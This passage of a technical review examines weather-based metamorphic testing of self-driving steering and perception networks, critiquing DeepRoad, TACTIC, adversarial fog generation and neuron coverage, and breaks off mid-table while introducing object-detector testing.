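To train UNIT, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow from 29 minutes of YouTube footage and 1,000 frames of hard rain from 69 minutes. They searched only for videos longer than 20 minutes, to get more varied images, and skipped consecutive frames that looked alike. They manually removed frames showing windscreen wipers, which could have spoiled the translated images. They cropped and resized all images to 320 × 240 pixels.

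The preprint's references list one video for each kind of weather, "Driving on snow Greenville, NC 1-4-2018 at 7:00am" and "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr". A single video is usually filmed on one trip, with one camera and through one windscreen. UNIT is trained to match the overall look of its target collection, so it can also learn other features specific to that video.

The snow translation may have changed the time of day as well as the weather. Seven in the morning in early January is around dawn, and Zhang and colleagues note that one of their translated snowy frames has a rather dark sky and a light in front of the car. They count this as a success for the network, but if the darkness came from the video, a violation could be a reaction to either change. The title of the rain video suggests that somebody recorded it for its sound. If the car was parked for much of that hour, the rainy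 collection contained very few different roads, and such a mismatch between collections can lead a translation network to alter the road.

Zhang and colleagues judged by eye that the translated images resembled the YouTube footage and kept the main features of the originals, such as the shape of the road and trees.

### The violation counts

The table gives the number of violations at four error bounds.

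| Weather | Model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DeepRoad can find thousands of inconsistent behaviours and measure how robust different models are. Autumn is the least robust and Rwightman the most. They suggest that Autumn does badly because it is a purely convolutional network and uses no information from earlier frames. They say its weakness would be hard to find with the original sunny data. In their example, a model like Autumn or Chauffeur might drive perfectly in sunshine but hit the kerb or an oncoming car in rain or snow.

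They also say that both models had ranked above Rwightman in the Udacity competition, which would make the result more striking. Autumn's ranking is hard to confirm because Ul Haq and colleagues found no score for it on the final leaderboard.

The ranking of the three models is the most consistent result in the table, because it is the same in rain and snow and at all four bounds. The differences are sometimes small, however. In rain at 10°, Chauffeur has only 54 more violations than Rwightman. Which weather produces more violations is less consistent. Rwightman has about twice as many violations in rain as in snow at 10°, but fewer in rain than in snow at every larger bound.

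Chauffeur is the only model that also appears in DeepTest, where Tian and colleagues reported 650 rain errors for it. DeepRoad's count of 710 is close only by coincidence, because the two tools count errors by different rules and both counts change several-fold with the chosen tolerance.

### How many frames, and how large an error?

Zhang and colleagues do not state how many frames lie behind each count. Autumn's 11,635 snow violations cannot all come from the episode of 5,614 frames, so the snow test must have used the longer episode or both. The preprint lists no other Udacity frames, which leaves these possibilities:

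| Violations at 10° | Count | Share of both episodes (20,826 frames) | Share of the longer episode (15,212 frames) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow, Autumn | 11,635 | 56% | 76% |
| Snow, Chauffeur | 4,839 | 23% | 32% |
| Snow, Rwightman | 334 | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Rain, Autumn | 5,279 | 25% | 35% |
| Rain, Chauffeur | 710 | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Rain, Rwightman | 656 | 3.1% | 4.3% |

The rain counts are all smaller than the number of frames in the shorter episode, so Zhang and colleagues could have used only that episode for rain. If so, Autumn failed on 94% of the episode's frames, Chauffeur on 13% and Rwightman on 12%. Autumn would then have failed more often in rain than in snow, even though its raw count is higher for snow, and Rwightman would have failed much more often in rain. The most natural reading is that every test used both episodes, but the paper is not clear on this.

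"Thousands of inconsistent behaviours" may also overstate the number of separate problems. At 20 frames per second, consecutive frames are almost identical, so a model that goes wrong on one bend for five seconds produces 100 violations. Chauffeur's 710 rain violations amount to about 36 seconds of video. A developer would want to know whether they came from dozens of short lapses or two or three long ones, and either could produce that count.

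The bounds are generous. A 10° violation is a large change in steering, so the test misses many smaller errors that could still matter on a road. Ul Haq and colleagues treat angles above 3° in the shorter episode as real bends and smaller ones as the driver's ordinary corrections. On their scale, a model could steer 9° for a bend in sunshine and drive straight on in the snow without violating the 10° bound. Du and colleagues report that always predicting zero, whatever the camera shows, gives an RMSE of 0.2076 on the competition's test frames, or about 5° on the same scale.

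This reading of the scale is hard to reconcile with the count at 40°. If the outputs run from −25° to 25°, two of them can differ by more than 40° only if the model steers hard one way in sunshine and hard the other way in snow. That is very unlikely on 10,239 frames of highway driving. Either Autumn's outputs went far outside the normal range, or Zhang and colleagues used a different conversion, which they don't explain. If they took the recorded values as radians, for example, 1 would mean about 57°, and a change of 40° would be well within the range. The three models can still be compared if the conversion was the same for all of them, but the bounds can't be taken as exact wheel angles.

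### Autumn's constant count

Autumn's rain count is 5,279 at every bound from 10° to 40°, so its output changed by more than 40° on 5,279 frames and by 10° or less on all the others.

Chauffeur's snow results show the pattern usually seen when a model gets gradually worse at following the road, with 2,734 differences between 10° and 20°, 1,012 between 20° and 30°, and 440 between 30° and 40°. Autumn's snow counts instead rise with the size of the difference, from 33 to 214 to 1,149 in the same ranges, with 10,239 above 40°. Its output seems to have jumped to an extreme value and stayed there. Bad weather could conceivably do this to a network, but so could a fault in how the translated frames reached it. A plot of Autumn's outputs over time would probably have shown which was more likely.

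Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that Autumn uses no history, does not fit its design. Autumn uses optical flow, which needs at least two frames. Oinar and Kim (2022), who reviewed the competition entries in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, say it also takes a weighted average of several past flow images. Autumn has a shorter memory than Chauffeur but depends more directly on movement between frames.

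This suggests another explanation, though it is an inference that Zhang and colleagues did not test. UNIT translates each frame separately, and nothing in its training requires the snow on a tree to look the same in the next frame. If the texture flickers, optical flow registers the flicker as movement, which Autumn uses to steer. Chauffeur would receive the same flickering images, but it extracts features from each image before combining the features from 100 images, which may smooth out some of the noise. If this explanation is right, many of Autumn's violations come from the translation method and are weak evidence of how snow affects it.

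Earlier frames could also have caused problems. Zhang and colleagues describe feeding the models pairs of original and translated images, but not which past frames Autumn and Chauffeur received. If the past frames stayed sunny and only the newest was snowy, the optical flow between them would be meaningless.

An experiment by Ul Haq and colleagues gives the flicker explanation some indirect support. They matched 92 sequences from a driving simulator with stretches of the real Udacity video that had similar steering angles, and compared each model's average error on the two. The errors differed by more than 2.5° in about 4% of the pairs for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. They suspect that Chauffeur relied too heavily on the texture of real photographs and that Autumn's optical-flow step protected it from this. Autumn handled artificial images better than Chauffeur when they formed a coherent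 video, but far worse when a network had generated them one at a time. But the simulated scenes were all sunny, so the weather may still account for the difference.

Real rain and snow also move across the picture, so Autumn might well fail in them for a similar reason, but the test can't establish that it does. UNIT can provide an easy control by encoding a sunny frame and decoding it as a sunny frame again. If Autumn also fails on those redrawn frames, the redrawing is causing the failures.

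Zhang and colleagues did not run the three models on real rain or snow, which would have been the obvious check. Their YouTube videos had no recorded steering angles and no sunny versions to compare with, so neither a human angle nor the metamorphic relation could serve as an oracle. Even without an oracle, they could have looked for plainly wrong output, such as a steering angle that jumps 40° from one real rainy frame to the next.

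### Rejecting unfamiliar images

The other half of DeepRoad, the input-validation module, addresses what a car should do in such weather. Ordinary software often checks its input before using it; a web form, for instance, may reject an empty field. Zhang and colleagues wanted a similar check for camera images, because a network trained on one distribution of images is not guaranteed to be accurate on images from another. The module should therefore detect such images and, instead of steering, advise the driver to take over.

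The module works in four steps. It first passes each image through VGGNet, an existing network for recognising objects in photographs. A layer in VGGNet produces a set of feature maps, each showing how strongly one visual feature appears at each position in the image. Zhang and colleagues use one layer's feature maps to represent the image's content.

For the style, they take another layer and compute its Gram matrix. If F is a table with one row for each feature and one column for each position, the Gram matrix is

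G = F · Fᵀ.

Each entry in the Gram matrix is the product of two features' strengths at each position, summed over all positions. If one feature has strengths 1, 0 and 2 at three positions and another has 0, 3 and 1, their entry is 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2. Rearranging the positions in the same way for both features would not change this sum. The matrix therefore records which features occur together but not where, which makes it a good description of textures such as snow or wet glass.

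Content and style together give a very long list of numbers for each image. The module shortens it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. In the experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept three directions, so each image became a point in three-dimensional space.

Finally, the module measures how far an image lies from the training images. Zhang and colleagues used 600 randomly chosen training images and averaged the distances to the nearest 100:

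score = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀₀) / 100,

where d₁ is the distance to the nearest training image, d₂ to the second nearest, and so on. They averaged because a single training image might itself be odd, and lying close to that one would prove little. If the score is above a threshold, the module rejects the image.

DeepRoad tested the module on 600 real images each of sunny, rainy and snowy scenes. At a threshold of 2.5, the module rejected 100% of the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. The groups no longer separated when PCA was applied directly to the images, without VGGNet.

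A module that rejects a fifth of sunny images would annoy drivers. The rejected images, which Zhang and colleagues call outliers, come from the same dataset as the training images, and the steering models perform well on that dataset. The researchers also chose the threshold only as an illustration, after seeing these images' distances, so the rates on new footage could be worse.

It is also unclear how much of the separation is due to weather. The sunny images were taken with the same camera and in the same region as the training images, while the rainy and snowy images come from YouTube, apparently from one video each. A different camera or windscreen alone might separate them. Zhang and colleagues attribute the tight clusters of rainy and snowy points to uniform textures and a lack of content in the images, but images from a single trip would cluster too. Sunny YouTube footage would have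 been a useful control.

PCA may also exaggerate the gap. Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the 600 training images and the 600 new images together. If half the images come from a sunny dataset and half from a rainy video, the direction of greatest variation is likely to be the one that separates the two. A car that has just driven into a shower would have only a few rainy frames, so the result might look quite different.

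Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested whether the module could raise an alarm a few seconds before a car crashed or left the road. DeepRoad's code was not available, so they rebuilt the module from the paper's description and trained it on 3,000 images instead of 600. They ran three steering models in Udacity's simulator while night, rain, snow and fog came and went.

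The rebuilt module predicted 172 of 526 such failures, or 33%. Stocco and colleagues' own tool, SelfOracle, predicted 405, or 77%, but raised false alarms in 12% of normal periods, compared with 10% for the rebuilt module. SelfOracle uses a network trained to reconstruct normal driving images and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of danger. Stocco and colleagues also found that DeepRoad's module was too slow and used too much memory to run in a moving car. *DeepGuard* (2021) reports a similar result in simulation, where its own method outperformed both.

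A competing method rebuilt for comparison seldom performs at its best, and Zhang and colleagues designed the module to recognise unfamiliar images, not to predict crashes. But a driver would want it to predict trouble, and unfamiliarity turned out to be a weak predictor.

### A fault in the model, or weather outside its scope?

DeepRoad's two parts treat rain differently. The metamorphic test counts a steering error in rain as a fault in the model, while the validation module treats rain as an invalid input, on which the model shouldn't be expected to work. Based on the reported figures, the module in a car that used both would reject every rainy image and hand control to the driver, so the Autumn model's 5,279 rain violations would not affect the car's steering.

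"Unfamiliar weather" can mean three things, which need to be separated. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish inputs outside the operational design domain, inputs inside it that are unlike the training data, and inputs that the model gets wrong.

A violation in snow is a defect only if the model's design domain includes snow. In that case, rejecting snowy frames is a stopgap until the developer has collected snowy training data. If the domain covers only dry roads, the car should hand over control in snow. The Udacity models were competition entries, and Zhang and colleagues do not specify a design domain for them, so we cannot tell from their counts which violations are defects and which come from using a model in conditions it was not intended for.

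Being unlike the training data is also different from being too hard for the model. Dario and colleagues take this point from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022): a model may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones. DeepRoad's own table contains an example. Rwightman's output stayed within 10° on about 98% of the translated snowy frames, while Autumn's changed by more than that on at least half of them. A filter that looks only at the images would treat both models alike. It would protect Autumn, but it would also take the wheel from Rwightman on thousands of frames where its steering had hardly changed. (Whether that steering was right is a separate matter.)

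Rejecting unfamiliar images is still a reasonable precaution in weather that nobody has tested. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) argues that the safety process in ISO 21448 should lead to a requirement for a filter that does this in driving systems. Metamorphic tests could help the filter reject fewer images unnecessarily by showing which unfamiliar conditions a particular model can handle. Some testers avoid the conflict by leaving the weather out. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) excluded rain and snow because less grip can change how a car should be driven.

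### The limits that Zhang and colleagues stated

The most serious weakness Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is that nobody can fully control what a GAN generates. They write that trees or cars may be missing from a translated image, which may threaten the validity of the metamorphic test, but they do not report how often objects went missing. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024) reports a similar problem with a different GAN-based tool, where the cars could no longer be seen in some rainy and daytime snow images.

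DeepRoad also had no objective measure of realism. The paper discusses the Inception Score, which uses an image classifier's output to rate generated images, but cites evidence that it is a poor guide for comparing generators. Instead, the paper prints examples for readers to judge, a method it calls straightforward but "less objective". This is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim that its snowy and rainy scenes can hardly be told from genuine ones.

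DeepRoad's researchers gave their validation module only real photographs, to be sure that the input was authentic. If they had also given it UNIT's snowy frames, they could have roughly checked whether these fell among the real snowy images, the sunny ones or somewhere else.

The Udacity dataset is small and the three networks are simple. Zhang and colleagues expect that a better model with enough training data would show far fewer violations, so the counts apply only to these three competition entries from the 2010s. The test also checks only steering, so a model that steered steadily would pass even if it drove at full motorway speed in heavy snow, where the first thing many drivers do is slow down.

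## How do TACTIC and adversarial fog search for the weather that causes most errors?

DeepRoad's counts measure how a steering model performs in one version of snow, but a model that handles a light dusting at noon may fail in heavy snow at dusk. Two other studies looked for the worst cases. TACTIC (Li et al., 2021) searches many versions of rain, snow and darkness for the ones that disturb a steering model most. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) trained a translation network to produce fog that changes a model's steering as much as possible.

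### TACTIC's search

Li and colleagues tested five conditions: night, sunshine, rain, snow by day and snow by night. For each one they trained a separate MUNIT network, which sets the look of an image with a style vector. The example images came from YouTube. The paper's references list five videos, so the footage for each condition probably comes from a single video. If so, the style vectors for rain cover only how rain looks in one video, plus whatever MUNIT extrapolates from it. Two of the five videos also appear in the DeepRoad preprint.

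A search for one bad style has five steps:

1. Pick a style vector at random.
2. Apply it to all 5,614 frames of the Udacity test set, so that every frame gets the same weather, and run the steering model on the results.
3. Give the style a fitness score, based on how much the steering changed and how much new activity the frames caused inside the steering model.
4. Make a changed copy of the style vector, score it in the same way, and keep whichever of the two scores higher.
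5. Repeat step 4 until 100 copies in a row have brought no improvement.

This is a (1+1) evolution strategy, named for the one parent and one offspring in each round. TACTIC runs the search four times for each condition and returns four "critical" styles. Li and colleagues stopped at four because further styles added little to the coverage of the network.

The method is slow. The last 100 unsuccessful copies alone require 561,400 translated frames. For a single steering model, finding one style took about 15 hours, which comes to 60 hours for one condition and 300 hours for all five.

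### The fitness score

The score of a style s is

F(s) = Fc(s) + Fd(s) / (1 + Fd(s)).

Fd is the average steering change over all frames, and dividing it by 1 + Fd keeps this term between 0 and 1. Fc, which also lies between 0 and 1, rewards variety. Without it, all four searches might find the same conditions, such as a dark, wet evening.

Li and colleagues measure variety by neuron coverage, the extent to which test images exercise a network's neurons. TACTIC can use either of two versions of this measure, both based on the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training images.

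- K-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) divides each neuron's range into k equal sections, 1,000 in these experiments. It is the share of all sections that at least one test image has reached.
- Neuron boundary coverage (NBC) concerns outputs outside the range. Each neuron has two outer regions, one below its lowest training output and one above its highest, and NBC is the share of these regions that the test images have reached.

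Suppose a neuron's training outputs ranged from 0 to 10, and k = 5 splits that range into five equal sections. Three test images produce outputs of 1, 3.5 and 12. The first two outputs fall into different sections and the third is above the range, so KMNC for this neuron is 2/5 and NBC is 1/2.

Fc is the number of regions a style reaches for the first time, divided by the number no earlier style had reached. Suppose a network has 100 neurons, and so 200 outer regions, and earlier styles have reached 20 of them. Style A reaches 18 of the other 180 and changes the steering by 10° on average. Style B reaches no new regions but changes the steering by 20°.

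| Style | Fc | F, with Fd in degrees | F, with Fd in radians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 + 10/11 = 1.009 | 0.10 + 0.175/1.175 = 0.249 |
| B | 0 | 0 + 20/21 = 0.952 | 0 + 0.349/1.349 = 0.259 |

The search would keep A if it measured steering angles in degrees and B if it measured them in radians. Li and colleagues weight steering and coverage equally but do not state the unit, so it is hard to know how the search balanced them. In degrees, a change of 10° already brings the steering part to 0.91, so coverage would decide many of the comparisons between larger changes.

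### Results on Dave-orig

The detailed results are for Dave-orig, a public version of NVIDIA's 2016 network, and use NBC as the coverage measure. Li and colleagues report that two other models, Dave-dropout and Chauffeur, gave consistent results.

They compared TACTIC with two simpler methods. One picks four random styles and does no searching. The other, random search, uses the same fitness score but replaces the evolution strategy with random sampling. Each method produced 4 × 5,614 = 22,456 translated frames per condition, and the counts are averages over ten runs. As shares of those frames, the violations were:

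| Condition | Random styles, 10° | Random search, 10° | TACTIC, 10° | Random styles, 40° | Random search, 40° | TACTIC, 40° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Night | 13% | 71% | 83% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 19% |
| Sunshine | 6% | 6% | 12% | 0% | 0% | <0.1% |
| Rain | 7% | 16% | 44% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Snow by day | 16% | 43% | 60% | <0.1% | <0.1% | 0.9% |
| Snow by night | 33% | 86% | 93% | 0.3% | 22% | 54% |

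At night, for example, Dave-orig violated the 10° bound 18,675 times on TACTIC's frames, against 2,971 times on frames with random styles. A tester who tried only a few random night styles would have thought the model was fairly steady at night.

Much of that gain comes from trying many styles, since random search alone raises the share from 13% to 71%. The evolution strategy matters more in rain and for very large errors. At the 40° bound, the strategy found about 4,304 violations at night, compared with 9 for random search.

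These percentages are for the worst weather the search could find. They do not show how often a car would encounter such weather, or even whether it exists.

DeepRoad makes only one version of each frame, so Li and colleagues trained its network on the same images and compared it with the average of TACTIC's styles. At 10°, Dave-orig had violations on 87% of TACTIC's night frames and 11% of DeepRoad's. The figures were 54% and 9% in rain, and 90% and 57% in snow by night. All of TACTIC's counts in this comparison are consistent with multiples of a quarter, which suggests that they average the four styles of one run instead of ten runs. TACTIC's 54% for rain is well above the 44% in the table, which gives some idea of how much a result can depend on the run.

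In daytime snow, DeepRoad reached slightly higher coverage than TACTIC (45.2% against 41.8% on KMNC, and 3.8% against 3.3% on NBC) but found only about a third as many violations (1,250 against 3,708).

### Fog trained to change the steering

TACTIC leaves the translation network as it is and searches through its styles. Machiraju and Balasubramanian put the search into the training. They took CycleGAN, which learns to translate images to fog and back, and added a term that rewards fog for changing the steering:

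L_total = (1 − α) × L_CycleGAN + α × L_regress

L_regress = θ − |N(φ(x)) − N(x)|

Here N is the steering model, x is a clear frame and φ(x) is its foggy version. Training minimizes L_total, and L_regress falls as the steering change grows. The weight α sets how much L_regress matters relative to CycleGAN's usual goals, and θ is the smallest steering change the researchers wanted. They chose α = 0.2 and θ = 0.5 radians, about 29°. Fog that changes the steering by 0.3 radians gives L_regress = 0.2, and a change of 1.2 radians gives −0.7.

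In the formula as written, θ is a constant added to the loss, so it does not affect how training adjusts the network. It therefore does not work as a target, and the generator gains as much from going beyond 0.5 radians as from reaching it. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that the images deteriorated with θ = 0 and looked good with θ = 0.5. The formula cannot explain this difference, which may come from chance variation between training runs or from a detail of the code.

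They trained the network on about 3,700 clear frames from the public SullyChen driving dataset and about 3,700 photographs of real fog in and around Zurich, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels. The steering models were AutoPilot, which extends NVIDIA's design, and a network from Comma AI. They repeated the experiment with DistanceGAN, another unpaired translation network, at α = 0.07.

To isolate the effect of the new term, they made two foggy versions of each frame, one with the term and one without, and compared the model's steering on the two. The average differences were large:

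| Translation network | AutoPilot | Comma AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CycleGAN | 1.09 radians (62°) | 0.76 radians (44°) |
| DistanceGAN | 1.31 radians (75°) | 0.58 radians (33°) |

These are angles of the steering wheel, which turns much further than the car's front wheels. They also varied widely between frames, and the 1.09-radian figure had a spread of ±0.9.

The new term seems to have changed what the fog looked like, or something else in the picture, more than how much of the scene the fog hid. Machiraju and Balasubramanian compared images with a standard measure of structural similarity, on which identical images score 1. Ordinary CycleGAN fog and the fog made to mislead AutoPilot scored almost the same against the clear frames (0.51 and 0.52), but they scored only 0.64 against each other.

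Retraining both steering models on fog of this kind cut AutoPilot's average deviation on foggy test frames from 1.81 to 0.17 radians, and the Comma AI model's from 1.88 to 0.20. The test fog came from the same method as the training fog, so the models may have learned to handle this generator's fog rather than fog in general. DeepTest's retraining had the same weakness. A harder test would be to train a new fog generator against the retrained models and check whether it can still mislead them.

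TACTIC has to find one style that causes errors across 5,614 frames, so its result resembles a description of weather. The fog generator can draw different fog for every frame, which gives it more freedom to find errors but also to create images that real fog would not produce.

### Bad weather or a bad picture?

A search for errors will also find faults in the translation network. Steering models often fail on strange images, such as those with a smeared road or a missing lane marking. Neither search separates errors caused by snow from errors caused by badly generated snow, because both raise the score.

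An image-translation fault that hardly matters in a test like DeepRoad's can dominate the results of a search. Suppose that one style in a hundred smears the road. Four random styles will include a smearing one about 4% of the time, but four searches that each try 100 random styles will find at least one about 98% of the time. The searches will tend to keep it, because a smeared road changes the steering a lot.

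The evolution strategy may make this worse. MUNIT is trained on style vectors sampled from a normal distribution, so few of them are extreme. TACTIC's fitness score has no term for realism and no penalty for moving far from the usual styles. If the search drifts outwards, it reaches styles that MUNIT was not trained to render properly. This could explain why evolution found thousands of very large errors at night where random search found almost none, though a rare and truly difficult kind of night would produce the same pattern. Li and colleagues could check by comparing the critical vectors with ordinary ones.

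When Machiraju and Balasubramanian raised α from 0.2 to 0.5, they found the image quality "completely wrecked". They also acknowledge that a network could cause the desired deviation by producing blank images. They rely on CycleGAN's round trip to prevent this, since it should be impossible to recover the original frame from a blank one. But training at α = 0.5 also included the round trip, and the images were still wrecked. Chu and colleagues also showed, in their work on hidden patterns, that a network can pass the round trip without keeping the details visible. Even at α = 0.2, Machiraju and Balasubramanian thought the fog looked better without the new term.

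Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this kind of search changes what an image shows. They ran five test generators on image classifiers and asked 220 people to label the results. One generator, Sinvad, changes the latent code of an image until the classifier stops giving the original label. When Sinvad started from photographs of the house number 5, people recognised 90% of the resulting images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. In most cases the search had turned the 5 into another digit, so the classifier had made no mistake. Sinvad did better on other image sets, keeping the right label on 58% of recognisable handwritten digits and 83% of recognisable images that started as pizza.

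TACTIC has some protection that Sinvad lacks. It changes only the style vector, so it should be less likely to bend a road than Sinvad is to change a digit, though it could still fade out the lane markings. TACTIC also averages the steering change over thousands of frames, so a fault that appears in only a few of them has little effect on the average.

Both studies answer the objection mainly with surveys in which people judged the realism of the images. These surveys are not enough, because an image can look real but no longer show the original scene, as with Riccio and Tonella's house numbers.

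TACTIC's sunshine results are better evidence of whether redrawing a frame causes errors by itself, although Li and colleagues do not use them this way. MUNIT redraws sunny frames in the style of another sunny video, and the search looks for errors as it does in the other conditions. It found violations of the 10° bound on only 12% of frames, and of the 30° bound on about 0.1%. Redrawing alone is therefore not enough to cause frequent large errors in Dave-orig, even with a search for them. MUNIT's mistakes could still explain some of the night and snow errors, because it has to invent much more in those conditions.

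The most extreme counts are still suspicious. In snow at night, Dave-orig's steering changed by more than 40° on over half the frames. A different conversion of units could explain this, as it could for Autumn's counts in DeepRoad. Otherwise, the model was probably reacting to an image in which it couldn't make out the road, rather than misjudging a snowy bend. A human driver might not have been able to make out the road either.

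### Is neuron coverage a useful goal?

The coverage part of TACTIC's score, NBC, could worsen the problem of faulty images. It rewards neuron outputs that never occurred during training, and both heavy snow and a patch of noise may cause such outputs.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, found that coverage measures do not separate valid test images from invalid ones. They ran three test generators on eight digit-recognition networks and used a model of the training data to classify the resulting images as valid or invalid. In 72% of comparisons, the invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones. That figure is somewhat inflated because one generator produced no valid images, so its third of the comparisons counted towards the 72% by default. Without that generator, the share is about 60%, so maximising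 coverage still would not steer a search towards valid images.

Li and colleagues included coverage because they expected images that activate new parts of a network to reveal new kinds of error. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues had already cast doubt on this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They measured coverage more simply, as the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. They built 2,095 sets of test images with two standard attack methods, which make small changes to the pixels, and varied how much weight the attacks also gave to increasing coverage. Then they checked whether sets with more coverage exposed more errors.

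Only 2 of 64 correlations between coverage and errors were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Higher coverage was strongly linked to more natural-looking images in only 1 of 64 results, and was linked to less natural-looking images in 44. Two of the eight networks were versions of NVIDIA's steering network, tested on Udacity frames. For those two, no correlation between coverage and errors was higher than 0.30.

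Harel-Canada and colleagues did not test KMNC or NBC, and they used pixel noise rather than weather. But *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) included both measures and concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of how many faults a test set detects. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation. When a high-coverage method finds many errors, it is probably because part of its search looks for errors.

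TACTIC's figures fit that explanation. In rain, it reached barely more coverage than DeepRoad, 40.7% against 40.2% on KMNC and 2.9% against 2.1% on NBC, but found six times as many violations. In daytime snow, it reached less coverage than DeepRoad but found three times as many violations. Li and colleagues replaced the evolution strategy to see what it contributed, but they kept the fitness score. Running TACTIC without Fc, the coverage term, would have shown whether coverage helped.

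Coverage-driven methods may find different errors from gradient-based ones, even if they do not find more. In a replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven methods were less effective than gradient-based ones, which change an image in the direction that increases the error. But they also found that retraining on gradient-based examples did not repair the defects that the coverage-driven methods had uncovered.

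Li and colleagues wanted coverage to lead TACTIC to different errors. However, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage is not the same as diversity. They were discussing a newer measure, but the point also applies to TACTIC. Four styles with high coverage might show four kinds of weather, or one kind with four different drawing faults. The doubts about coverage do not reduce TACTIC's violation counts, but they leave little support for the claim that its errors are more diverse.

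### Later searches

Dola and colleagues proposed reducing the number of faulty images by adding a term to the search that rewards images resembling the training data. With one of the generators, this produced 5.6 times as many valid images of handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many of house numbers. The method catches strange images but not convincing ones with the wrong content. When Riccio and Tonella applied Dola and colleagues' checker to Sinvad's house numbers, it accepted all of them, including the many that no longer showed a 5. A similar checker for driving images could accept a convincing image of a straight road where there should have been a bend.

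*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* describes DESIGNATE, a 2024 tool that starts from a driving simulator. The search chooses the car's position and direction. The simulator provides a map that labels every pixel as road, car, building and so on, and a GAN turns the map into a realistic street scene, so the correct labels are known in advance. DESIGNATE tests networks that label pixels, and it searches for images on which the network's accuracy, scored from 0 to 1, is low. It gives a score of 2 to any image that seems not to match its map, so the search discards that image. The tool uses a rule of thumb to make this check, although according to the paper only a person can really judge the match. To measure diversity, DESIGNATE compares the content of the images instead of using neuron coverage. It found more distinct failures than TACTIC, and images on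 which the tested network did worse, but the comparison used a labelling task, whereas Li and colleagues designed TACTIC for steering.

Newer tools restrict what the search may change, and they often use diffusion models, which build an image from noise in small steps. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) combines image masks with a written description of the weather. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) targets a network that maps the road around the car. It starts from real photographs, guides the generator with the true road layout, and steers the search towards a named change such as a wet surface. The search suppressed 57.7% of the network's detections of road boundaries.

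Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the effect by compressing and filtering the images, but this restored only 19–36% of the lost detections, compared with 54–81% for an ordinary attack that adds pixel noise. Most of the errors therefore did not depend on a faint pattern like the one Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's images. They could still depend on visible faults, since two AI models judged 80–84% of the pictures realistic, compared with at least 96% of the real photographs.

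Generators have improved, but Ning and colleagues, who built the video system RealWeather, wrote in 2026 that existing methods still compromise between making the weather realistic and keeping the scene faithful to the original.

TACTIC's results are also hard to act on, because its style vectors have no labels. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) searches through named features instead. The user supplies a tree of concepts, such as the type and colour of the vehicle ahead, and a diffusion model changes one concept at a time. A second AI model then answers questions about the images that the driving model fails on to find what they share, and the search continues with more specific concepts.

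One test concerned the rule that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is less than 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The search found that the tested system often broke this rule when the diffusion model turned the vehicle ahead into a truck or coloured it blue, green or teal. The analysis had added teal, which was not in the original tree. A developer can respond by collecting pictures of trucks and teal cars. The method assumes that the diffusion model changes only the chosen feature and does not move the vehicle. If the new truck appears 15 metres ahead instead of 8, accelerating no longer breaks the rule.

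## How is the same test applied to object detectors?

DeepRoad and TACTIC compare two steering angles, so a single subtraction shows whether a pair of frames violates the relation. The perception component of a modular driving system usually contains an object detector, a network that finds vehicles, pedestrians, signs and traffic lights in a camera image. For each object, it outputs a rectangle around the object called a bounding box, a class such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The relation is still f(τ(x)) = f(x), but each side is now a list of boxes, and the two lists may differ in length.

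Researchers have tested object detectors this way less often than steering models. Song and colleagues surveyed 91 studies and list only three that specifically target object detection and two others that target the perception module.

### Matching boxes by overlap

The tester first has to work out which box on the translated frame belongs to which box on the original. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU):

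IoU = area that both boxes share / total area that they cover.

If a car's box is 100 pixels wide and 60 high and shifts sideways by 20 pixels, the original and shifted boxes share 4,800 pixels and together cover 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. After a shift of 40 pixels, it is 0.43. Testers often count two boxes as a match if their IoU is at least 0.5. This threshold serves the same purpose as the error bound for steering angles.

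Suppose a sunny frame shows three cars, a truck and a pedestrian, and the detector finds all five. A GAN turns the frame into a night scene, on which the detector outputs these boxes:

| Box on the night frame | Confidence | Object there in the original | IoU | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
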